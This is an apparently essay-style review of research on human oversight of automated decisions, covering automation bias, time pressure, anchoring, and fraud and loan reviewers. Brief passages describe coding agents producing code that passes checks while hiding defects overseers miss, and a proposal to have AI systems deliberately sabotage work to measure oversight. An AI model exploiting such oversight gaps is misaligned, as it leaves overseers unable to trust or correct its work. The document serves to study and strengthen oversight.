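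He could test this by predicting what the score would be without the two low months. If he understands the system, he should be able to say whether it would be 60, 50 or 40. The paragraph gives him no way to choose, so a confident answer would be a sign of the illusion. A bank could ask its officers a few such questions and compare their answers with the system's actual scores. It would learn more this way than by asking them whether they found the explanations clear.

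People who feel they understand a system are sometimes right. In a 2025 study that Marusich and colleagues describe, Martens and colleagues turned SHAP values into short narratives. People who read the narratives usually did much better on objective tests of how the model reasoned than people who had the raw values. But the narratives didn't affect how often readers' own decisions agreed with the model's. Understanding what a system did is useful, but the officer also has to judge whether the system should have done it.

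An overseer may know things that bear on a decision but aren't in any file, such as how quickly a local electrician with a good reputation can find work again. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested how people use such knowledge by showing 752 participants, acting as hiring managers, brief, extensive or no reasoning from an AI system. Seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI more but rely less on knowledge that only they had.

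### What an explanation has to let the officer do

An explanation reduces the keyhole effect if the officer can use it to check something against evidence outside the explanation in the time he has. "Irregular income: £640 in January and £710 in February, usually about £2,900" would meet this condition if the figures linked to the deposits. He could find the two months in seconds and ask the electrician what happened. "Elevated risk in view of the applicant's circumstances" would not meet it, even if the rest of the explanation were well written, because it doesn't identify anything he could check.

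A button that scored the file again without the low months would also help. He could see from the new score, whether 60, 50 or 40, if the broken wrist changes the outcome. Calculating a single new score should take little computation. Finding the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval can take much more, and one person interviewed by Evite and colleagues called this "a very expensive search if it's a big model".

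The officer also needs a reason to press the button. The larger bonus made people check mazes more carefully, but Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that targets for speed and output push officials to accept what the system proposes. Some explanations are also written for someone other than the officer. One interviewee told Evite and colleagues that explainability was "for the regulator mostly", and a document that satisfies an auditor may give the officer nothing to test.

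Scoring the file again would show what the system does with irregular income, but not whether irregular income makes people default. To find that out, the bank would have to compare the repayment records of many borrowers, and it has no such records for the people it refused.

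## How time pressure changes the way a case is reviewed

A fraud reviewer who has to clear 400 stopped payments in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. Suppose she takes 45 seconds to read a screen and decide, and another 90 seconds if she opens the customer's full file. The 400 screens take five hours. In the other two hours she can open 80 files, so she has to decide the remaining 320 cases from the score and the three reasons. Even if she spent only 18 seconds on each screen, she could open only half the files.

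Her timetable alone prevents her from opening most of the files. Suppose 10 of the 400 decisions contain an error that only the full file would reveal. If she opened 80 files at random, she would find two of the ten on average. Choosing the cases that look doubtful wouldn't help much, because nothing on the screen distinguishes these ten from the rest.

A slightly longer queue greatly reduces the number of files she can open, because the screens already take up most of her day. If the queue grows by a fifth, to 480 payments, the screens take six hours and she can open 40 files, half as many as before. With 560 payments, she can't open any.

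### Three ways of saving time

People under a deadline can work faster, look at less, or change their decision rule. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, observed all three among 16 students at Duke University. The students repeatedly chose one of four gambles, which had the same four possible outcomes but paid different amounts for each, up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen covered the payoffs and probabilities. A box opened when a student moved the cursor onto it and closed when the cursor left, so the students saw one number at a time. This very narrow keyhole let the researchers record what each student looked at and for how long.

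Without a time limit, the students opened boxes 35 times on average before choosing. With a 15-second limit, they opened boxes 17 times, and the average look lasted 0.49 seconds instead of 0.67. They spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%). They were also more likely to compare all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, rather than study one whole gamble at a time. This suggests that they changed their decision rule, but the evidence is weaker because one measure of the change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, while another passed it.

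Ten other students had 25 seconds. They also worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but they showed only weak signs of concentrating on the most likely outcome and no sign of changing their rule. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then become selective, and change their rule only if they are still short of time. This order is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of two small groups.

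The students with 15 seconds chose noticeably worse gambles than usual in the first half of the session. By the second half they did about as well as without a limit, so people can adapt to a deadline with some practice.

### Effort and accuracy

According to Payne and colleagues, people choose a decision rule by weighing the effort it takes against its chance of finding the best option. The researchers measure effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a number, adding two numbers or comparing them.

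Suppose the fraud reviewer has time to open one more file and must choose between two payments. She rates how suspicious each payment looks on three attributes, from 0 to 10, and weights each attribute by how much it matters.

| | Amount | Payee | Device | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 3 | 2 | |
| Payment A | 8 | 3 | 2 | 53 |
| Payment B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 67 |

To weigh every attribute, she reads three weights and six ratings, does six multiplications and four additions, and compares the two totals. This takes 20 steps and leads her to open file B. To use only the most important attribute, she reads the three weights, makes two comparisons to find the largest, which is the weight for the amount, and then reads and compares the two ratings for the amount. This takes 8 steps and leads her to open file A.

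The rules disagree because B looks worse on everything except the amount. If the weights were 8, 1 and 1, the totals would be 69 and 63, both rules would choose A, and the 12 extra steps would not have changed her decision. A simple rule therefore does best when one attribute matters far more than the others.

A deadline changes how the two methods compare. A reviewer who has to stop after 11 steps of the longer method has a total for A but hasn't looked at B. She would already have finished if she had used the shorter rule.

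Payne and colleagues used a computer simulation to compare ten decision rules, with and without a limit on the number of steps. On their scale, a random choice scored 0% and full weighting without a limit scored 100%. When the weights were very unequal and there was no limit, using only the most important attribute scored 90% with about 40% of the steps that full weighting took. With a limit of 50 steps, full weighting fell to about 20% in one of the four settings. A rule that discarded options for failing on the most important attribute, then on the next, fell only from 69% to 56%, and it was the most accurate of the ten in three settings. Under the limit, checking every option on a few attributes usually led to better choices than examining only some of the options in detail.

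Professionals seem to do something similar. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes pilots using AI support to decide where to land in an emergency. In the more urgent of two scenarios, the pilots tended to check only the nearest airport, while in the other they compared several in detail. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain all of this.

So a reviewer who switches to a simple rule under pressure isn't necessarily being careless, although researchers disagree about how far this defence of shortcuts goes. Still, she can't judge the effort the rule saves and the harm it does equally well. She notices within a few cases how much effort "refuse anything above 80" saves her, but she may never hear about the tenants whose rent it stopped.

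### When the system has already given an answer

Agreeing with a recommendation takes fewer steps than almost any other way of deciding, so people in a hurry would presumably do it more often. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested this with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Members of the public played doctors and used a sick alien's symptoms and a page of rules to choose a medicine for it. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

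In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer. Others saw one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could carry on after that. Some participants saw the advice at the start, some saw it only after giving an answer of their own, and some had no advice. (A fourth group had a mixture.)

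| | Score out of 100, without and with timer | Seconds per case, without and with timer | Flawed advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66, 51 | 86, 44 | |
| Advice first | 77, 74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 79, 76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

The advice helped people in a hurry. Reviewers who saw it first lost only three points of accuracy when they nearly halved their time per case, while those without advice lost 15. But they also followed flawed advice much more often, 59% of the time instead of 41%. About four in ten recommendations were flawed, so reviewers repeated roughly seven more of the system's errors in every 100 cases. A bank employs reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, but if it tracked only their overall accuracy, it could miss that they had become worse at this.

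In the other experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in alternate blocks. The timer made no significant difference to how often they followed flawed advice that they had seen first. One reason may be that people kept working quickly after the timer disappeared. If reviewers do this too, those who rush through a busy morning may keep rushing through a quiet afternoon, though a 20-minute experiment can't show how long such habits last.

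Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found a different result with pathologists in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathologists and other trained staff to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside them. For half the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires.

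People abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of the 560 estimates they made with AI, or about 7%. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. But the countdown made people move further towards the advice on average. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% and the system says 40%. Moving 0.49 of the way towards the system's estimate takes her to about 30%, and moving 0.55 of the way takes her to 31%. If her first estimate was right, both answers are on the wrong side of 25%, so each counts as one overturned judgement, but the second is further from the truth. In the 38 cases, the average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under the countdown. That is a large increase, but with only 19 cases on each side, much of it could be due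 to chance.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the system was right, so wrong advice must have overturned correct judgements in more than 7% of the cases where the two conflicted. The advice also corrected 29 mistaken judgements and made estimates more accurate on average.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, found that the system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the person's own earlier estimate, and that the system's influence grew under the countdown. This adds detail but isn't an independent result.

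The effect of a small shift towards the system's view depends on the type of decision. The fraud reviewer can only release or refuse a payment, so a small shift matters only if it is enough to change her decision. A loan officer who sets a credit limit may move £300 further towards the system's figure on every case without ever seeming to change his mind.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement may be explained by when people are short of time. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem and give a first answer from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to reconsider, while the effect of having longer for the first answer varied with the task. People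 tended to stick to their first answers overall.

People short of time may keep whatever answer they already have, which would explain both findings. Time pressure would then make them rely more on the system's recommendation if they start with it, but give them less time to reconsider if they start with their own judgement. The larger alien experiment only partly supports this, because people who answered first also followed flawed advice more with the timer on. However, the increase was small, and the experiment didn't separate the two phases as Cao and colleagues did.

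*Deciding Fast and Slow* instead used time to weaken the influence of the AI's answer, and reports that this worked in an experiment. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people depended more on automation under time limits and another in which they depended less, so the effect clearly isn't the same for every task.

The fraud reviewer is in the worse position, because the system has stopped the payment and shown her a score of 87 before she begins. The bank could hide the score until she has recorded her own view. In the alien experiment, people with the timer took 14 seconds longer per case when they answered first. If the reviewer lost that much time on each of her 400 cases, she could open only 17 files instead of 80. Her judgement would be more independent but based on less information. The bank might do better to hide the score only on difficult cases, if it can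 identify them.

People also differ in how much they rely on flawed advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who followed it more than others in the first ten minutes mostly still did so in the last ten. When the researchers split participants into two halves by this reliance, the half that relied less outscored both the AI and the people working without it, while the other half did not outscore both. Part of this difference comes from how the groups were formed, since copying fewer flawed answers raises a person's score. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

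Among people who followed the advice more heavily, seeing it only after answering raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The others did not clearly benefit from the delay. This analysis was exploratory, so a bank would want to test the finding before building different screens for different reviewers. Personality questionnaires were poor predictors of who would rely too much on the advice.

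The pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the system, as did those who were more confident when working alone. Those who were more confident while using the system tended to rely on it more. A reviewer who says she feels sure of her decisions may therefore judge well on her own, or she may find the score reassuring.

When time was short, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described putting finishing a task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. Some had knowingly decided that a task didn't deserve close attention, while others hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less. They could also keep prompting and reading without really thinking about the content, so a record of clicks would be weak evidence that a reviewer had examined a case.

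### Deadlines, queues and events too fast for people

Most of these experiments set a time limit on a single case. Some financial work has the same kind of limit. A bank might have two hours to release or refuse a transfer, however few others are waiting. More staff can help because someone can open the transfer sooner, and a second reviewer can check the device while the first checks the payee.

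Preparation helps too. Some of the pilots had a plan ready when the emergency came and used the AI system to confirm it, which saved them time. Pilots were no faster with a version of the system that only recommended an airport than with one that gave continuous support, perhaps because they still had to check the recommendation.

In a long queue, no single case has a deadline, but every minute spent on one case leaves less time for the others. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually face this kind of time pressure, with a number of specimens to get through, so the study's ten-second countdown may not show how people behave at work.

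*When time is money* describes two experiments that come closer to this, in which delay reduced what people could earn. People told to aim for accuracy earned less on average than people told to save effort. They presumably lost more money through delay than they gained from better choices. This result depends on how much delay costs compared with a mistake, so a bank shouldn't take it to mean that its reviewers ought to hurry. A wrongly refused rent payment may cost the customer far more than it costs the bank.

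Adding staff helps a great deal when there is a queue. If two reviewers share the 400 payments, the screens still take five hours in total, which leaves a combined nine hours for files. That is enough to open 360 files, compared with 80 for one reviewer. The bank could also shorten the queue by having the system stop fewer payments, at the risk of letting more thefts through.

Extra staff help much less when events move faster than people can react. Suppose a faulty trading program sends 50 orders a second. The risk manager takes 10 seconds to notice a problem, a minute to work out that the program is at fault and 5 seconds to stop it. By then it has sent 3,750 orders. A better display might halve the time needed to identify the cause, and a colleague might notice the problem sooner. But even if someone could understand the problem and stop the program in one second, it would already have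 sent 50 orders, and ten such people would respond no faster than the quickest of them could alone.

Some trading failures last long enough for people to step in. In 2012, for example, the American firm Knight Capital sent out faulty orders for about 45 minutes. When a fault does its damage in a second, people have to decide beforehand how many orders or how large a loss must stop the program.

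## The shortcuts overseers use, and when they work

Overseers take shortcuts even when they have plenty of time, because checking a decision takes effort, most checks find nothing wrong, and the system has usually supplied an answer already. Each of these four shortcuts replaces a hard question with an easier one and lets through a different kind of error.

| Shortcut | Cue | Question it replaces | Error it lets through |
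|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the system's output | A score, a recommendation or the absence of an alert | Is this decision right? | Wrong advice, or a problem the system didn't flag |
| Start from the system's number and adjust | A figure already in the box | What figure does the evidence support? | A large error that the overseer only partly corrects |
| Trust a proxy | A sensible plan or a passed test | Did the system do the work properly? | Work that departs from the plan, or a fault the test doesn't cover |
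| Check only what looks odd | An unusual amount or a long delay | Which cases are most likely to be wrong? | An error that looks ordinary |

### Accepting the system's output

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias as relying on automated cues as a heuristic instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, trace the idea to earlier research on aircraft crews.

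Mosier and Skitka distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system didn't point out. The reviewer makes an error of commission if she refuses the rent payment. A risk manager who watches a trading program is more exposed to errors of omission, because he may assume that the program is working if he sees no alert.

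*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn about a bad prescription, people missed 28.7% more errors than with no software. So people could have found some of these errors, but they looked less carefully when the software gave no warning.

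Automation bias doesn't appear everywhere. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies with 2,854 participants, who acted as school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. In the third study, civil servants followed the algorithm's predictions less. That study took place shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm to flag people who claimed childcare benefits.

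These studies compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a person, so they can't rule out that participants relied too much on both. One of them also found that people followed a low prediction more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan name. A bank's reviewers might similarly accept the system's output more readily when it fits a stereotype.

A low override rate is hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that the officials agreed too often, because a group with an 18% chance of reoffending might still be much riskier than other prisoners. To judge the officials, we would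 need to know how often they agreed with the system when the evidence contradicted it.

### Adjusting from the system's number

When an overseer has to choose a figure, such as a credit limit, she may start from the system's proposal and adjust it up or down. Psychologists call the starting figure an anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant anchor pulls people's estimates towards it.

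According to Rosbach and colleagues, it would generally be rational to move about halfway towards well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's own estimate, but people usually move only about 30% of the way. A loan officer who would have set a limit of £4,000 could reasonably settle on £5,000 if the system proposes £6,000. But if he sees the £6,000 before he has thought about the case, he has no independent estimate to combine with it.

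In one experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 260 people judged nine fictional criminal cases from witness testimony, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong in three. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the system gave a high probability of guilt, people who had seen this advice rated the defendant's guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who hadn't seen it yet. The advice influenced the first group, but they still leaned heavily towards innocence, so they hadn't simply adopted the system's answer.

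Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people correct the worst recommendations. They recruited 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommended rank, which came from a statistical model or another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their recommendations were almost identical. They required 108 participants to submit the recommendation unchanged and let the other 184 adjust it first.

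People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just approving them. But their predictions were slightly worse, off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't make changes. They were also more confident in their predictions.

Overseers changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 points off, compared with 64% of the rest. When they changed a recommendation, they moved it by 9.6 points if the error was larger and 11.3 if it was smaller. This happened with advice from both the model and another person.

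Even careful participants may have been unable to notice these large errors, because they had the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile did brilliantly in the test, the model would be badly wrong and nothing in the profile would show it. This explains why participants had little chance of correcting such errors, though not why they intervened slightly less often in those cases. A loan officer who can telephone the applicant has a better chance. The participants also received no feedback during the task, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes.

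### Trusting a plan or a passed test

Some work is too long for anyone to check in full, so overseers check something shorter instead. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how this happens with software agents, AI systems that plan and write code with little supervision. They interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into themes.

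The developers often set limits on an agent or drafted a plan with it before it began. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of their accounts of oversight concerned the finished code, and they described four heuristics for reviewing it:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done;
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct;
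- skimming the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries for signs of trouble;
- trusting the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

One developer looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did between the plan and the result. Another had released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted they didn't know the language well enough to judge. Others were stricter. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, and several reviewed code less strictly only for prototypes.

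The sample was small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They were experienced users with plenty of resources, so less expert overseers may find the work harder. The researchers didn't count the errors that the developers missed, so we can't tell from the interviews how often each heuristic failed.

*Looks Fine to Me* describes a controlled experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread evidence that did.

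Passed tests can still be a good reason to accept code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued that if tests captured everything the software had to do, nobody would need to read the code. The overseer would then have to judge the tests.

### Checking only what looks odd

An overseer who can't examine everything can reasonably start with cases that look odd. Some developers became suspicious when an agent ran for an unusually long time or a conversation grew very long. The specialists who checked an AI system's marking also felt they did better when they searched selectively.

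Checking only the cases that look odd works if errors tend to look odd, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors that people can't reliably detect by reviewing the output. In fraud, thieves make some errors look ordinary on purpose. A thief who knows that banks question large transfers can send several small ones, and a reviewer who looks only for unusual amounts will miss them.

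The reviewer's idea of what is odd also depends on what she has seen recently. If a faulty update stops fifty rent payments in a morning, the first few cases may surprise her, but by lunchtime a stopped payment will seem normal.

A system's good record can lead an overseer to check all its work less closely. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* examined an AI system's work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift.

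### Are the shortcuts mistakes?

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend their developers by appealing to bounded rationality, an idea associated with the economist Herbert Simon. People have limited time, information and ability to calculate, so they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules can lead to good decisions when they suit the environment where people use them. In simulations by Payne and colleagues, for example, choosing on the most important attribute worked well when that attribute mattered far more than the others.

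Researchers who study biases, following Tversky and Kahneman, emphasise that shortcuts can produce errors in a consistent direction. If every loan officer moves credit limits £300 too far towards the recommendations of a system that sets them too high, the errors don't cancel out across the bank, as they partly would if some limits were £300 too high and others £300 too low. Adding a second officer who uses the same shortcut won't help much.

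The two authors who analysed the developers' interviews disagreed in a similar way. One saw the heuristics as risky shortcuts, while the other saw them as ways of coping. They went back to the transcripts to see why developers used the heuristics, and concluded that they were imperfect but necessary for a good enough review. I find this only partly convincing. Developers clearly need some shortcuts, but that doesn't show that these ones are good enough.

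Both sides could agree that accepting a system's output is sensible when the system is almost always right and its mistakes do little harm. But the overseer may not be able to tell when those conditions no longer hold. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a fraud reviewer gets so little feedback that she can keep using a bad rule for years.

### When a check is worth its cost

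A check pays for itself on average when

error probability × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of the check

Suppose opening a customer's full file takes the fraud reviewer 90 seconds, which costs the bank 75p. If 2% of decisions are wrong, each wrong decision costs £200, and opening the file gives her a 50% chance of catching an error, then each file she opens saves £2 on average (0.02 × £200 × 0.5). That is more than the 75p cost, so she should open it.

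The reviewer has to estimate the error rate from the errors she finds. If, as in the earlier example, 40% of errors show on her screen and she spots 90% of those, she finds errors in 0.72% of cases (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.9). If she takes this for the true error rate, opening a file seems to save only 72p, which is less than opening it costs. She therefore stops opening files, which makes her even less likely to find the errors that would change her mind.

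She reads the screen before deciding whether to open the file, and catches about 7 of the 20 errors in 1,000 decisions that way. About 13 errors remain among the other 993 decisions, so the error rate in those cases is still 1.3%, and opening each file would save about £1.30 on average.

The 0.72% is a good figure for judging whether to read the screen. It counts only the errors she catches, so the bank can multiply it by £200 to get the saving from each screen she reads, which is £1.44. Her mistake is to use it to value a deeper check, which could find errors the screen doesn't show.

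According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. If 70% of errors are visible in the file, the reviewer recognises 80% of those, and 90% of her corrections take effect in time, the chance that an error is caught and corrected in time is about 50%. Training her to recognise more errors won't help if her corrections arrive after the money has gone.

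A firm can't tell from a system's accuracy alone how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%.

The calculation sometimes favours opening fewer files. If only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, opening a file would save 10p on average, and the reviewer would be right to skip most. She should still check a transfer on which a mistake would cost £50,000, because opening that file would save £25 on average. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research suggesting that people examine a system's output more closely when missing a problem would have worse consequences.

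The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the customer £200 in late fees but costs the bank only £20. At the original 2% error rate, each file the reviewer opens saves customers £2 on average but saves the bank only 20p, so the bank has no financial reason to pay for the check.

The error rate can also change without warning. A reviewer can reasonably skip most files when the error rate is 0.1%, but doing so after a faulty update raises that rate would be a serious mistake, and her screen might look the same in both cases.

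### Asking for a judgement first

One remedy, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function, is to interrupt the shortcut before the overseer can accept the system's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test in which people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, while others used designs meant to make them think first, such as one that made them wait for the suggestion.

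The analysis covered 199 people. When the system picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. Across all questions, including those the system got right, the two groups with AI did about equally well, and both did better than people working alone.

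Agudo and colleagues found that the benefit of judging a case first can disappear once people see the system's answer. In their other experiment, 150 people judged three criminal cases, and the AI system was wrong in the last one. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the people who had judged first saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2% were right. This was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had the advice from the start.

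A bank that asks its reviewer for her own judgement before showing her the system's score should keep a record of that judgement. If she says "release" and then changes to "refuse" after seeing the score, the bank could send the case to a colleague. Otherwise, the bank loses the independent opinion it paid for when she changes her answer to match the system's.

Asking people to judge before they see the advice also lowers accuracy when the system is right. In the two cases with correct advice, 63.2% of people who had already seen the advice judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't. Forcing designs don't always reduce bias, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such designs failed to do so, particularly among people who tended to enjoy demanding thought less.

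The question an overseer has to answer also affects how much they over-rely on the system. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work more mentally demanding, but participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been no help or even harmful.

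### Pointing to a case without recommending an answer

A system can also tell people that a decision matters without telling them what to decide. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, as they describe in an article for the Wharton School and INSEAD. At critical moments, players saw the best move in some games, learned only that the moment was critical in others, and had no help in the rest.

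Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players who learned only that the moment was critical improved less at first, but also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, knowing that a moment was critical gave more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while weaker players gained less from it.

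A bank could try something similar by replacing "refuse, score 87" with "check this payment carefully". But a chess player who is told that a moment matters can see the whole board and think it through, while the reviewer would still have only three reasons on her screen. The message would help more if it linked to the relevant part of the customer's file and the bank gave her time to read it.

### Planting errors to see whether anyone catches them

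With all of these designs, the reviewer still doesn't learn which errors she has missed. A bank could show her by adding cases to her queue that it knows the system got wrong, provided her decisions on them don't affect real customers. Five a day, on top of her 400 payments, would take her about five minutes, and after 20 working days she would have seen 100. If she caught 36, the bank could show her the other 64, which would give her a better idea of when to open a file.

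*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a related test for organisations that use AI systems in research. The organisation would instruct a system to sabotage its work in a controlled setting, then measure what percentage of the harmful actions its oversight caught, overall and for each type of task. According to the paper, this wouldn't quite measure how well oversight works in practice.

The bank would have the same problem, because it can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and a reviewer may learn to recognise the planted errors. If they are much more common than real ones, she may also become too suspicious and start overturning sound decisions. The bank would need to count the sound decisions she overturns as well as the planted errors she catches.

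## Experiments with people who review financial decisions

Much of the evidence so far comes from students, pathologists, programmers and members of the public. A few researchers have studied people whose work is closer to that of a fraud reviewer or loan officer, and the results are less consistent. A risk score seemed to hurt three fraud analysts' performance in one experiment and improve it in another. Bankers and recruiters mostly ignored an AI system's advice, but it still influenced their choices.

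### Fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional analysts who review doubtful orders for an online retailer. The researchers used past orders whose outcome they knew, half of them fraudulent, and asked the analysts to accept or decline each one. At first the analysts saw only the details of the order, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. Later they also saw the system's risk score, and finally the six facts that had contributed most to that score. Three methods, including SHAP, supplied these lists of facts.

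With the order details alone, the analysts were right 62% of the time. When they also saw the score, they were faster but right only 51% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though that gain could easily be due to chance.

A year later, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, under conditions closer to their real work (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, 2022). Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, the actual rate among orders the retailer sends for review. The analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They reviewed 500 orders in each of seven conditions, two of which were placebos. In one placebo, the six "reasons" were facts picked at random, and in the other they were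 obviously irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the order's time stamp.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
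| Details, score and placebo explanation | not tested | not tested | 81–83% | 56–62 | 9.0–9.7% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate. The lower fraud rate can't explain the reversal by arithmetic alone. At the 2021 error rates, analysts reviewing orders that were 15% fraudulent would still have been less accurate with the score (about 72%) than without it (about 77%). In the 2021 study, the analysts may have judged orders differently because half were fraudulent, far more than they were used to. Chance may also have played a part, since that study used only 200 orders for each of the first two conditions, and its drop in accuracy was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08).

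### Why accuracy is a poor measure here

An analyst who approved every order in the second experiment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the three professionals were in any condition, but would have let through every fraud. The researchers therefore estimated how much revenue the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer.

They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the order's value, to cover the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more thieves. They counted blocking an honest customer as a loss of 0.8 times the order's value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer who would later have spent three times the order's value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).

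Suppose 100 orders are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. Approving them all would cost $4,500, or about 13% of the $34,000 that the 85 honest customers are worth in present and future sales. The analysts lost about 9% by the same measure, with or without the score. Their work was therefore more useful than their accuracy figure suggests, but the score didn't significantly improve it. The score led them to block fewer honest customers, but they caught about half of the frauds with or without it.

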